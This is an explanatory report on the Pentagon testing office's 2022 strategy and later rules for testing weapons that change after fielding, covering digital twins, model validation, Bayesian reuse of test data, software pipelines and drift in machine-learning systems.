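# The Pentagon Testing Office's 2022 Strategy and the Testing of Weapons Built to Change over Time

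## The testing office, its 2022 strategy and the problem of changing systems

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the realistic testing of major US weapons and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. In June 2022 its director, Nickolas Guertin, issued a short strategy with five broad goals, or pillars, and in April 2023 he issued a plan for carrying it out. The fourth pillar concerns weapons that keep changing after they reach the troops, through software updates and machine learning. A testing process designed for a fixed product is poorly suited to such weapons.

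### Operational testing and the office's powers

A new weapon usually goes through contractor testing, then developmental testing, then operational testing, as Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting director in early 2025, explained in the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report for 2024. Developmental testing is mostly done by the developer and the military program buying the weapon. It checks the system against its technical specifications, such as whether a radar picks up a target of a certain size at a certain range. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions to learn whether it works in their missions. A radar that meets every specification can still fail operational testing because its crew cannot keep it running or an enemy jams it.

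Testers judge a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability, as defined in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that set the current rules. Effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is how well the unit can keep the system working in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, logistics and training. Survivability is how well the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Testers also judge the lethality of offensive weapons. Much of the evidence on survivability and lethality comes from live fire testing, in which testers attack a combat-ready system with real threats or fire the weapon at realistic targets. These threats now include cyberattacks as well as missiles and shells.

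Each military department has an operational test agency that plans and runs its operational tests. The testing office, which Congress created in 1983, oversees these agencies and is separate from the programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a summary of the same statute, the director can only advise on developmental testing but may send observers to tests and has access to the services' records, data and simulations. The director must also send defense leaders and Congress an annual report by 31 January.

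The office's strongest power is its authority to approve how programs on its oversight list are tested. By law the list includes the largest acquisition programs, and the director adds others because of their cost, their military importance or congressional interest. Under the Department of Defense instruction, no operational or live fire test of a listed program may begin until the director has approved the test plan and the broader test strategy behind it. Staff then analyze the data independently of the test agency and report to the Secretary, the congressional defense committees and the officials who decide on the purchase. A major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the director has submitted that report. The report does not have to be favorable, so the director can delay a weapon or embarrass its sponsors but cannot veto its purchase.

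According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 10, §4171*, tests based only on models, simulations or documents do not count as operational testing, so they cannot meet the legal requirement. This limit matters because the strategy relies heavily on digital models.

### Guertin and the problem of a changing product

Guertin became the eighth director on 20 December 2021. He had spent four decades in military and civilian roles in submarine operations, shipbuilding, weapons development and testing, and acquisition, and had most recently done applied research, according to DOT&E's *Hon. Nickolas H. Guertin*. His staff had finished that year's annual report before he arrived, but he added a promise in the *Director's Foreword* to examine the department's test infrastructure, tools, processes and workforce over the next year.

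He had signed the strategy five months earlier when the President nominated him, in November 2022, to lead Navy research, development and acquisition. DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present* lists his last day as 19 December 2023, less than eight months after the plan came out. O'Toole filled in until 8 April 2024, when Douglas Schmidt, a computer science professor at Vanderbilt University, took over.

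An invented case shows the problem that Guertin's strategy addresses. Suppose an army unit tests release 4 of a radar's software in March and the report comes out in September. If the maker ships a new release every two months, crews will be using release 7 by the time they read the report. The report may be accurate about release 4, and its verdict may still hold for release 7, but nobody can be sure without more testing. A full field test every two months would take ranges, crews and money that the services cannot spare. The pace in this example is not extreme. Programs on the department's software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules for software, must deliver new capabilities at least once a year after the first delivery, and the department encourages them to go faster.

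Guertin wrote in the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report for 2022 that "seemingly simple changes" to a fielded system may alter its effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, as well as how it works with other systems. The performance of a machine-learning system can change even when nobody has changed its software. A model may do worse when real data differ from the data it was trained on, which testers call drift. An enemy who changes tactics can also make earlier test findings out of date.

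*Proven Warfighting Capabilities Delivered at the Speed of Need* (Hobson, Werner and colleagues, 2023), written by four members of the office's staff, makes the most direct case against the existing method. It argues that an approach centered on "one large test" before full-rate production does not suit software that developers upgrade rapidly. The approach makes sense for hardware, since the thousandth vehicle off a production line is much like the tenth. The paper uses the way developers now build software to explain why a test verdict should become outdated, but it gives no example of a weapon for which this happened and does not measure how often it does.

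### Seven drivers and five pillars

Hobson and colleagues list seven drivers of the strategy. The first is software, which requires testers to work alongside developers from the first code to deployment, though they concede that nobody has fully worked out how testers can do this and stay independent. Artificial intelligence adds systems whose behavior depends on context and may change in use, so the staff ask whether testing them should ever end. Joint operations link sensors and weapons from several services, so testing one system at a time can miss failures in the links between them. All this produces more data than testers can handle without shared storage and automated analysis.

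The fifth driver is speed, because capable adversaries press the department to field weapons sooner. For this, the staff recommend adaptive testing, in which early results determine how much more testing is needed. It takes fewer trials to show that a system falls far short of its reliability requirement than to show that a system slightly exceeds it. The list ends with culture and talent. Test organizations are scattered and disagree about the value of simulation, while private employers compete for the software and AI specialists the testers need.

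The worry behind these drivers was at least two decades old. DOT&E later recalled warning in its annual report for fiscal year 2000 that weapons technology was outdistancing the ability to test it. In January 2021, Guertin's predecessor, Robert Behler, released a plan for the science and technology of testing itself. DOT&E traces the modernization effort to that plan and treats Guertin's five pillars as its codification.

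Under the first pillar, "Test the way we fight", testers would judge whole missions, with many systems working together in a realistic copy of the battlefield. The second would speed up delivery through shared test data, faster analysis and engineering models that expose faults early. The third is meant to find and fix weaknesses that an enemy could exploit with conventional weapons or through cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum or space. The fifth covers recruiting, training and retaining testers.

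The fourth pillar, "Pioneer T&E [test and evaluation] of weapon systems built to change over time", calls for testing systems repeatedly throughout their lives, including after fielding. Reformers have long urged engineers to "shift left", or test earlier on a program's timeline, which is drawn from left to right. Guertin wanted testers to "look right" as well. He proposed working with the test community to decide how and when to retest systems that have changed substantially since fielding, and agreeing with users and buyers on how to monitor fielded systems continuously.

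Of the strategy's twelve lines of effort, the strands of work under the pillars, three belong here:

- **Digital twins.** A digital twin is a detailed digital model of a physical system that takes in data from that system to stay up to date. Testers could attack a twin again and again as the weapon and the threat evolve. Before relying on it they need verification (a check that developers built the model as specified), validation (a check that it matches reality well enough) and accreditation (official acceptance for a stated use).
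- **AI-based systems.** Testers would watch for drift in fielded models. They would also have to show that the systems meet the department's ethical principles, among them that AI be traceable and governable.
- **Software-reliant systems.** Testers would automate more of their work and examine the tools and pipelines that produce the software, including the open-source and third-party code that goes into it.

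Continuous evaluation, which means testing and monitoring a system throughout its life, connects the three. Guertin did not expect it to replace field tests. He wrote that digital twins would "aid, but not obviate" the need for live testing, and that another live test would probably be needed if a twin's results diverged substantially from experience in the field.

### The 2023 plan and its force

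The Strategy Implementation Plan, or I-Plan (DOT&E, 2023), is dated 24 April 2023 and has three phases. In the first, the office would catalog work already under way across the test community, choose measures of progress and continue projects it had already funded. In the second, it would look for duplicated work and for gaps, such as tasks without a clear owner, and set up a system of governance. In the third, it would rank the gaps, find people and money to close them, and carry out the most urgent work. The office meant to settle priorities and resources before fiscal year 2024, which was about five months away, and then issue a fuller plan for the whole test community.

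Alongside the phases, the plan has tables of products with targets for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025. The main ones under the fourth pillar were these:

| Product | 2023 target | 2024 target | 2025 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on digital twins | Case studies and a draft guide | Published manual | Continuous checks on the credibility of twins in programs |
| Research agenda for testing AI | One use case and a list of gaps | Action plan with resources | Pilot project to close gaps |
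| Manual on assessing AI-enabled systems | Draft | Final guidance, with a demonstration on one program | Updates and use in real programs |
| Guidance on testing software factories | Updated guide | Coursework and examples | Use in acquisition programs |
| Guidance on advanced tools for generating tests | Published guidance | Coursework and examples | Use in acquisition programs |

Most of the targets for the first two years are documents, which the office could largely write itself, while those for 2025 mostly depend on weapons programs changing what they do. The plan also proposes measures, such as the number of programs that use credible digital twins and the number of systems whose performance the department can monitor digitally, but gives no starting figures or numerical goals for them. The office described these measures as suggestions and a placeholder until the 2024 update.

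The under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment and for research and engineering endorsed the plan, as did the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, said the plan captured many initiatives the Navy was already pursuing, and the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, wrote "I resonate with the aspirations". None of the five officials named a sum of money, a program or a deadline.

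Near the end of the plan, the office states that it is "not directing any of the actions" in it and that success would depend on the test community's participation and willingness to share information. To get digital twins into testing under the fourth pillar, for example, the office needed cooperation from the services, two under secretaries' organizations, the intelligence agencies and the managers of individual programs, and it commands none of them. A program manager who ignored the plan broke no rule. The office could still press for the same ideas one program at a time, because it could reject an inadequate test plan for any program on the oversight list, but it already had that power by law.

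### From plan to binding rules

The ideas acquired more force on 9 December 2024, a month before Schmidt left office, when he approved DoD Instruction 5000.98. It applies across the Department of Defense and replaces the passages on operational and live fire testing in an instruction of 2020. Five manuals of the same date accompany it:

- 5000.96, on testing software;
- 5000.97, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the department's first manual on that subject;
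- 5000.99, on survivability and lethality testing;
- 5000.100, on the master plans and strategies that set out a program's testing;
- 5000.102, on the verification, validation and accreditation of models and simulations.

The instruction's key passage for changing systems covers follow-on operational testing, which comes after the initial operational test and checks whether modifications, wear, new missions or new threats have changed performance. Test agencies must now plan "more dynamic" follow-on testing for systems meant to evolve quickly, and the instruction gives software-intensive and AI-enabled systems as examples. It does not define "more dynamic" or set an interval between tests. It also generally exempts urgent purchases and the "middle tier" pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding from follow-on testing, though new technology can reach troops fastest by these routes.

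Program managers have a separate duty to choose, with the test organizations, measures and clear, quantifiable triggers for re-examining a fielded system, including for drift. A trigger could be the passage of a set time or a change of mission. Programs on the faster pathways are not exempt, but each program sets its own thresholds, so two similar weapons could return to testing at very different times.

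## Digital twins, simulation and evidence from earlier versions

In the invented radar example, crews were already using release 7 of the software when the report on release 4 arrived. Guertin's office proposed two ways to learn about a new release without repeating the whole field test. Testers could run trials on a digital model that engineers update to match the radar, or they could count the results from release 4 as partial evidence about release 7. Both methods can reduce the number of live tests needed, but they can also mislead testers who underestimate how much a change matters.

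### How a digital twin would work in testing

An ordinary simulation of the radar represents its design, so engineers can write it before the first radar exists, and it may stay the same for years. A digital twin represents actual equipment, and in the 2023 plan DOT&E treats the continuing flow of data from that equipment as the twin's defining feature. Some newer twins take sensor readings in real time, predict how the equipment will behave and send information back to it.

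A simulation without that link can still be very useful. The Army's test command models its vehicle test ranges digitally, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Army officials told GAO that they can run far more trials this way than on a physical range, and can simulate weather that the range may not have on the day of a test.

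For the radar, testing with a twin would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers build the model from the radar's design, its software and measurements of its parts.
2. They connect it to radars in service, which send back data on settings, faults and performance.
3. Before a live test, they use the twin to predict the result, for example that the radar will detect a small drone at 20 kilometers in heavy rain.
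4. Testers run the live test. If the radar detects the drone only at 14 kilometers, the engineers look for the cause and correct the model.
5. Testers compare the corrected model with fresh live trials, since a model adjusted to give 14 kilometers will naturally give 14 kilometers.
6. Once the match is good enough, testers use the twin for trials that would be too dangerous, costly or frequent to run live.

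The plan's example of the last step is repeated cyberattacks. A live attack can disable working equipment, and owners often will not allow it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers among the limitations of that year's tests. On a digital twin, a team can try an attack, reset the twin and try again on the next release, and the developer can fix a weakness before it reaches the troops.

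However, a twin has only the weaknesses that its builders reproduced. A model that predicts the radar's range very well may contain none of its network software, so testers would learn nothing about the radar's security from a failed cyberattack on the model. Testers could find a software flaw with a twin that runs the radar's real code, but the same twin could be useless for predicting performance in rain. They therefore need to approve a twin separately for each purpose.

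The office concedes in the plan that twins "create new verification, validation, and accreditation challenges" but does not say what they are. One follows from the method. When release 7 comes out, engineers can load it into the twin, but testers' confidence in the twin rests on comparisons made with release 4, so someone has to compare the twin with the real radar again.

The data link quickly reveals a growing mismatch between the twin and the radar, but only under conditions that the radar meets in daily use. In peacetime, a radar sends back plenty of data on airliners and weather but very little on enemy jamming. The plan's remedy was an "agile and iterative" validation process that would improve the twin as new live data came in. The office intended to describe this process in an addendum to the department's manual on modeling and simulation.

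### What DoD Manual 5000.102 requires

The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies to any model whose results replace live data that an operational or live fire evaluation needs. It lists digital twins among its examples but has no separate rules for them. The testing office wrote it under a Department of Defense instruction that lets it set validation policy for models used in these tests. Models still only supplement the live testing that the law requires.

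Accreditation is always for an intended use. The service's operational test agency accredits models for operational tests, and live fire organizations accredit them for live fire tests. They must write down at the start what performance and how much uncertainty they will accept. They cannot accredit a model until its manager has completed verification and validation for the range of conditions in which they plan to use it. For a program on the oversight list, they must accredit the model before the runs that count as official results, unless the director grants a waiver.

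The same manager is responsible for developing and validating the model. Independent scrutiny comes later, from the organization that accredits the model and from the testing office, which reviews the validation plan and analyzes the results. In its fiscal 2025 reports, the office was still recommending "robust and independent" verification, validation and accreditation.

The manual also bars managers from validating a model with data that they used to create, fit or train it. This rule is awkward for a digital twin because engineers want to feed it every reading they receive, which would leave no data to check it with. They must hold some data back or pay for new trials.

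Managers must also estimate two kinds of uncertainty. The uncertainty from random variation shrinks as testers add samples, but a constant error does not. If the twin's antenna is slightly more sensitive than the real one, a million runs will produce a precise but wrong result. Only a comparison with something outside the model, preferably the real radar, is likely to reveal the error.

Before collecting live data, programs must calculate how much they need and choose test conditions that cover as much of the intended use as possible. Where live data are missing, they may validate parts of a model separately or extrapolate from well-established physical laws, provided they state the limitations. The manual warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation. This seriously limits how useful digital twins can be, because testers most want a model for conditions they cannot create live,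 which is where the model is hardest to check.

The main safeguard for a system that keeps changing is a review whenever a program wants to reuse a validated model. Reviewers must check that the earlier work meets the manual's procedures and applies to the new use. Validation plans must include version control, and reports must track how well the model agrees with later live tests. The manual sets no interval for these reviews and no threshold for how much the weapon must change before validation starts again. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation Used in Operational Test*, a memo that the manual replaced, already allowed programs to reuse old validation data if the test plan explained why the data were relevant.

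The manual was still in force in July 2026, when *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), showed no changes to it. It may soon change, because the testing office announced in March 2026 that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. Programs can also consult the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), which two Pentagon test offices jointly developed, but such guidance is generally optional.

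### Carrying test results forward

Guertin's other proposal, to carry data forward from early prototypes to the evaluation of production-standard systems, does not require a model of how the weapon works. The second pillar of the 2023 plan suggests using Bayesian or similar methods for this. The office planned to build a prototype decision tool in fiscal 2023, using a past program as its example, then test it in 2024 and extend it to more programs in 2025. The plan contains no formula and does not specify how much an old result should count.

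Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible answer is before the new data arrive, and updates it with those data. For a weapon that either hits or misses, the simplest prior is uniform, treating every hit rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *h* hits in *n* shots, the average estimate of the hit rate is then (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The following numbers are an illustration and not the office's method. Version 1 of a missile hits 45 targets in 50 shots. The maker changes the guidance software, and version 2 hits 6 in 10. If testers give each old shot a weight *w* between 0 and 1, their estimate for version 2 is:

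(1 + 45*w* + 6) / (2 + 50*w* + 10)

| Weight on version 1's shots | Estimated hit rate of version 2 | 95% range | Probability that the true rate is below 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore them) | 7/12 = 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 95% |
| 1/5 | 16/22 = 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| 1 (pool everything) | 52/62 = 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 20% |

Suppose the missile must hit at least 80% of the time. With full pooling, version 2 appears to pass, but its own ten shots suggest that it got worse. A missile with a true hit rate of 90% would hit six or fewer of ten targets in only about one test in 80. Pooling hides this because version 1 supplied 50 of the 60 shots. Even if version 2 had missed all ten targets, the pooled estimate would be 0.74. The pooled range is also much narrower, which makes the misleading estimate look more reliable.

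A weight of one fifth treats the 50 old shots as ten, with nine hits and one miss. This makes the problem visible again while still using some of the earlier evidence. The weight is a judgment about how similar the two versions are and can't be calculated from the data. Full pooling would be reasonable if the maker had only changed the color of a warning light, since ignoring 50 expensive shots would be wasteful. But if the maker had replaced the seeker, which finds the target, it might be right to give the old shots almost no weight.

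Software makes this judgment harder because, as Guertin warned, seemingly simple changes can have wide effects. To keep a program from picking whichever weight gives it a pass, testers can fix the weight given to the old data before they see the new results, and always report the new version's results separately. More elaborate statistical methods adjust the weight according to how well the old and new data agree, but ten shots provide little data for judging that agreement.

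### Use in weapons programs

GAO found little sign that digital twins were being used to test major weapons. From August 2023 to December 2025, its staff compared binding test policies with the practices of leading companies, interviewed officials and visited one test organization in each military department. They also read the acquisition strategies and test plans of eight programs. None of these documents discussed using digital twins for testing to support iterative development, in which a team repeatedly builds, tests and improves a product.

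Eight programs cannot represent the whole department, and GAO did not claim that they do. But GAO chose them partly because officials or documents had identified them as possible users of modern design tools or test methods, so a typical program is unlikely to be further ahead. The finding concerns written plans, and engineers may have used digital twins in work the plans did not cover.

The acquisition strategy for the T-7A, an Air Force training jet, does not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. Air Force officials told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had taken an extra year of negotiations on some programs. The Navy did not fully use an iterative test process for its Ford-class aircraft carriers. The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft program plans to use digital tools, but within a conventional test approach.

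Testers often get involved after the important decisions have been made. Officials from nearly half of the eight programs said they had not asked the test community for advice on the acquisition strategy, the document that guides what the government will buy from the contractor. Testers also depend on programs to pay for digital tools. Under Manual 5000.102, test organizations are supposed to work with program managers on contracts that secure access to models, data and the contractor's experts, but the manual took effect in December 2024, too late to shape contracts already signed.

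GAO made 13 recommendations. In most of them, it calls for the same three changes at different levels of the department: testers should help shape acquisition strategies, including access to digital twins; test plans should be iterative and use digital twins; and programs should agree with users on how to collect user feedback throughout testing.

| Policy to change | Recommendations | Reply in the 2025 review | Target date as of March 2026 |
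| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department-wide testing and engineering | 3 | Partly agreed | End of 2026 |
| Air Force testing | 3 | Agreed | End of 2026 |
| Army testing | 3 | Agreed | End of 2027 |
| Navy testing | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, none for the third |
| Department-wide acquisition | 1 | Agreed | January 2028 |

All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO's online record. The record also describes some replies differently, listing the Pentagon as agreeing fully with the first three and the Air Force as agreeing only partly with its own. The Pentagon had argued that test policy lacks the authority to require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies, so the acquisition policy would have to change first. Based on the dates in the table, that change may come more than a year after the new test policy. The Navy rejected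 the recommendation on user agreements because it considered its existing rules on consulting fleet operators sufficient.

The Pentagon also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations. GAO left that to the department and relied on the record of companies that develop complex products quickly. Their record is reasonable evidence that digital twins can speed up development, but weaker evidence that they can predict how a weapon will perform in combat, where the opponent is trying to make it fail and there are far fewer real results to check a model against.

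Programs that do rely on models have trouble finding the resources to validate them. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans and 28 master plans or test strategies. It refused one test plan and one master plan, both because there were not enough resources to verify, validate and accredit the models needed for an adequate assessment. The summary of its annual report does not name the programs. The refusals show that the office was willing to withhold approval to enforce validation, though it rarely did. More often it approved documents with conditions, which commonly concerned plans for validating models.

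The office also found problems after testing. Of 26 system evaluations that year, it judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included poor modeling and tests of systems that differed from the ones in the field.

Even a perfect digital twin of an American weapon has to be tested against a credible model of the enemy. The office reports that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the department can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent programs for shipboard electronic warfare equipment had only two threat models for operational testing that the intelligence community had validated.

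## Continuous evaluation of software and machine learning

The maker of the hypothetical radar can ship a release every two months because software does much of the work of building and checking new code. Programmers submit each change to a pipeline, a chain of tools that assembles the code, tests it, scans it for security holes and prepares it for delivery. The people and tools that run one or more pipelines make up a software factory. Releases 4 and 7 come from the same factory, so testers who have examined it know something about a release they have never seen in the field.

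### Testing the pipeline as well as the product

In the 2023 plan, DOT&E proposed continuous functional, operational and cybersecurity testing of software factories. An attacker who gets into a pipeline can plant malicious code in every later release, and a badly written automated test will let the same fault through each time. The office also wanted automated tools to collect data during development and after fielding. The radar's pipeline could rerun all its tests overnight whenever the code changes. Radars in service could report crashes and lost tracks, which developers would turn into tests for the next release.

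Another process in the plan would link small pieces of development work to whole missions. Developers often split their work into "user stories", each describing one thing a user needs to do, such as marking an aircraft as friendly. If testers can trace each story to the missions that depend on it, they know which missions to test first after a change.

The plan also called for software bills of materials, which list the components in a program, including open-source and third-party code. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used open-source library, the department could use these lists to look up which weapons contain it, though the lists don't help with undiscovered flaws.

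The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) made much of this mandatory and replaced 2010 guidelines for testing information and business systems. It assigns test activities to each stage of the software's life, with a decision between stages on whether the software is ready to move on.

| Stage | Examples of test activities | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Modeling threats, ranking tests by risk to the mission | Program manager |
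| Build | Testing small units of code, rerunning old tests, monitoring the bill of materials | Software developer |
| Test and release | Testing parts together, security tests, early operational assessment | Contractor or integrated test team; operational testers for the assessment |
| Deliver | Heavy-load tests, acceptance tests by users, second operational assessment | Same as above |
| Deploy | Initial or follow-on operational test | Operational testers |
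| Operate | Monitoring performance in use | Operators |

Software factories, including those run by contractors, must send test results to a secure shared repository in near real time. Program managers must automate testing wherever economically or technically possible, give testers access to the contractor's pipelines and data, and budget for the necessary tools and licenses. The factories must undergo survivability tests against realistic threats. Operational testers must confirm that software can be rolled back to an earlier release under realistic conditions.

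Each program's test strategy must include testing in realistic missions for every software release. But test agencies have to run an independent operational test only when the data from development are insufficient to evaluate the system, so the requirement does not necessarily mean an unaffordable field test every two months. A release that rearranges a menu might pass on pipeline data, while one that changes how the radar filters out rain probably should not. The manual sets no threshold for sufficiency, so testers and program managers will have to decide case by case.

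The manual is weaker on staffing. Hobson and colleagues wanted testers to work alongside developers from the start of coding, but the manual requires test agencies to place their people and tools inside the development process only "as resources allow".

AI tools now write some of the code as well. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction from the department's chief information officer that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a human must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a coding model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, testers could use these records to find the affected projects. The instruction governs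 software development and does not add an operational test.

### How a model gets worse without changing

Rollback and bills of materials help when somebody has changed the code. Drift can occur when nobody has.

Suppose an invented AI model looks for targets in drone images. It finds 95% of the common targets and 60% of the rare ones. The share of real targets that a model finds is its recall. During testing, 90% of targets are common and 10% are rare, so overall recall is:

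0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%

A year later the enemy relies on different equipment, and the mix is 40% common and 60% rare:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%

The model has not changed, but it now misses 26 of every 100 targets instead of 8.5. If the requirement was 85% recall, the model passed its test but now falls below the requirement in use. If the testers had reported recall separately for each kind of target, a commander could have calculated the new overall recall from the new mix of targets.

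This drift is fairly easy to monitor if the model can distinguish the two kinds of target. Rare targets made up about 7% of its detections during testing and make up about 49% after the change, an increase that an automatic alarm could detect. The effect of camouflage is harder to notice. If the enemy hides its common equipment better and the model's recall for it drops to 70%, overall recall falls to 69% with the original mix of targets. The model then detects fewer targets, and its users may conclude that fewer are there. To discover the problem, somebody has to check a sample of images by hand or compare the detections with another source.

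The testing office sponsored university research on ways to test such systems under project WRT-1071. The project produced the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), whose sponsors included Hobson and Werner, and a second-year report, Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

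### Four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the binding rules for AI. It starts with data because a model's behavior comes from the examples developers train it on.

| Dataset | Use | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers teach the model with it | Developers and testers, but testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
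| Validation | Developers check learning and adjust the model's settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the trained model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance | Testers and a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the data, but not developers |

The independent dataset must not share any examples with the other three. It must represent realistic operations and include conditions unlike those in the training data. Testers may use real data, synthetic data or both.

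Developers should not see the test data, because they could use it to pick a model that scored well by chance. Suppose they train 20 models, each of which finds 80% of targets in the field, and score them all on the same 100 targets. If the models' errors are unrelated, chance alone will give the best one a score of about 87%. The developers would pick that model, but it would still find only 80% of targets in the field.

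Continuous evaluation gradually weakens this protection because developers learn a little about the hidden data each time testers report a score. The manual suggests enlarging the independent dataset over time, which helps if testers keep adding new cases, including plenty of rare ones. A set of 100 targets in the original 90/10 mix contains only ten rare targets, and the missile example showed that ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty.

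### From the model to its users

Testers may first examine the model alone, including how well it withstands deliberate attacks. According to the manual, developers can train a model twice on the same data and get two different models. Testers therefore cannot assume that a good score for the old model applies to a retrained one.

The manual requires testing a model within the whole system. Engineers may have to compress a model to fit a weapon's computer, for instance, and this can change the model's output. Testers must also examine how the model interacts with other components and what happens when it makes a mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (2025) reports that, at the launch of a think-tank study of AI testing, the study's author described an autonomous pilot that worked in simulation but behaved differently in a real plane.

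Testers must also find out whether operators can predict and interpret the system's actions, how much work the system can handle, and whether operators recognize unexpected behavior in time to react. A detector with 74% recall could still be useful to a crew that knows it misses many rare targets, but it could be dangerous to a crew that assumes the road is clear whenever the screen shows no targets.

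The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice, intended for developmental testers. Testers usually try an ordinary weapon in selected conditions and estimate its performance between them, because performance tends to change smoothly. A machine-learning model, however, can fail abruptly between two conditions in which it did well. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring worst-case as well as average performance, using automated searches that choose each attempt to make the model fail based on earlier results. These searches need an accredited simulation, so the problems of validating digital models apply here too.

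### Five principles that are hard to score

Operational testers must also assess AI systems against the department's five ethical principles:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care.
- **Equitable:** the system is fair and operates without bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand its technology, data and methods.
- **Reliable:** it has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
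- **Governable:** it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

Testers can check governability fairly directly by provoking bad behavior and trying to stop the system. They have much less guidance on equity, because the manual sets no measure or pass mark for it. In a target detector, equity could mean equal recall for different kinds of vehicle or equal rates of mistaking civilians for fighters in different regions, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

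The manual refers testers to a toolkit from the department's chief digital and AI officer, but help may be scarce. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions, GAO finds* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026.

### When to test again

Each program's test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or surroundings that may require more testing. The program manager must write down the criteria that trigger new operational or live fire tests after fielding. For the invented detector, one criterion could be that rare targets make up more than 20% of detections for a week. Each program chooses its own values, as it does for the triggers in the general instruction on operational testing.

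Test organizations must enable timely detection of data drift and support safeguards for fielded systems, such as automatic alerts, shutoffs and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version works well after a bad update, but it would probably not help with the drift in the example, because the earlier version learned from the same old mix of targets or an even older one. The program would have to restrict the model's use or retrain it with more examples of rare targets and test it again.

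This kind of evaluation requires a contract that gives testers access to the developer's data and models. Testers cannot confirm that their independent dataset has no examples in common with the training data unless they can see the training data. If a company keeps its model secret, testers may be unable to reproduce its results or find out why it failed. The manual therefore makes program managers responsible for securing the data, trained models and associated rights that testers need. Test organizations are supposed to help shape contracts that also cover training methods and access to the developer's computing environment. If the program waits until after it awards the contract, the government has much less leverage to get these things and may have to pay extra.

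### What the AI manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answers, such as images labeled "tank" or "truck". It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions achieve a goal. The testing office promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

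The manual's title covers autonomous systems, but the manual excludes reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training them. The exclusion matters for weapons in particular, because the guidebook for developmental testers lists automated defensive weapons, electronic warfare and the navigation of autonomous vehicles among the uses of reinforcement learning.

The Department of War's official list showed both the software and AI manuals unchanged in July 2026, so no amendment had filled the gap by then. The developmental guidebook describes testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves fuller coverage of both methods to future releases. Webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, invited people to help with a second version, but the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no second version through April 2026.

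Generative AI has become an everyday tool in the department. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative models, had almost 1.7 million users. The department added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal in August 2026, alongside Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Security testers look for ways to break in or steal data, while operational testers would check whether a unit works better with the tool and notices its mistakes.

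The number of people using an office assistant does not by itself show that troops are fighting with untested AI, but the distinction between office tools and weapons is becoming less clear. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 reported AI uses in the department as of February. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out multistep tasks with limited supervision. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, describes a January 2026 memorandum in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven projects to speed up military use of AI. One is to develop AI agents for battle management, and such agents usually rely on generative models.

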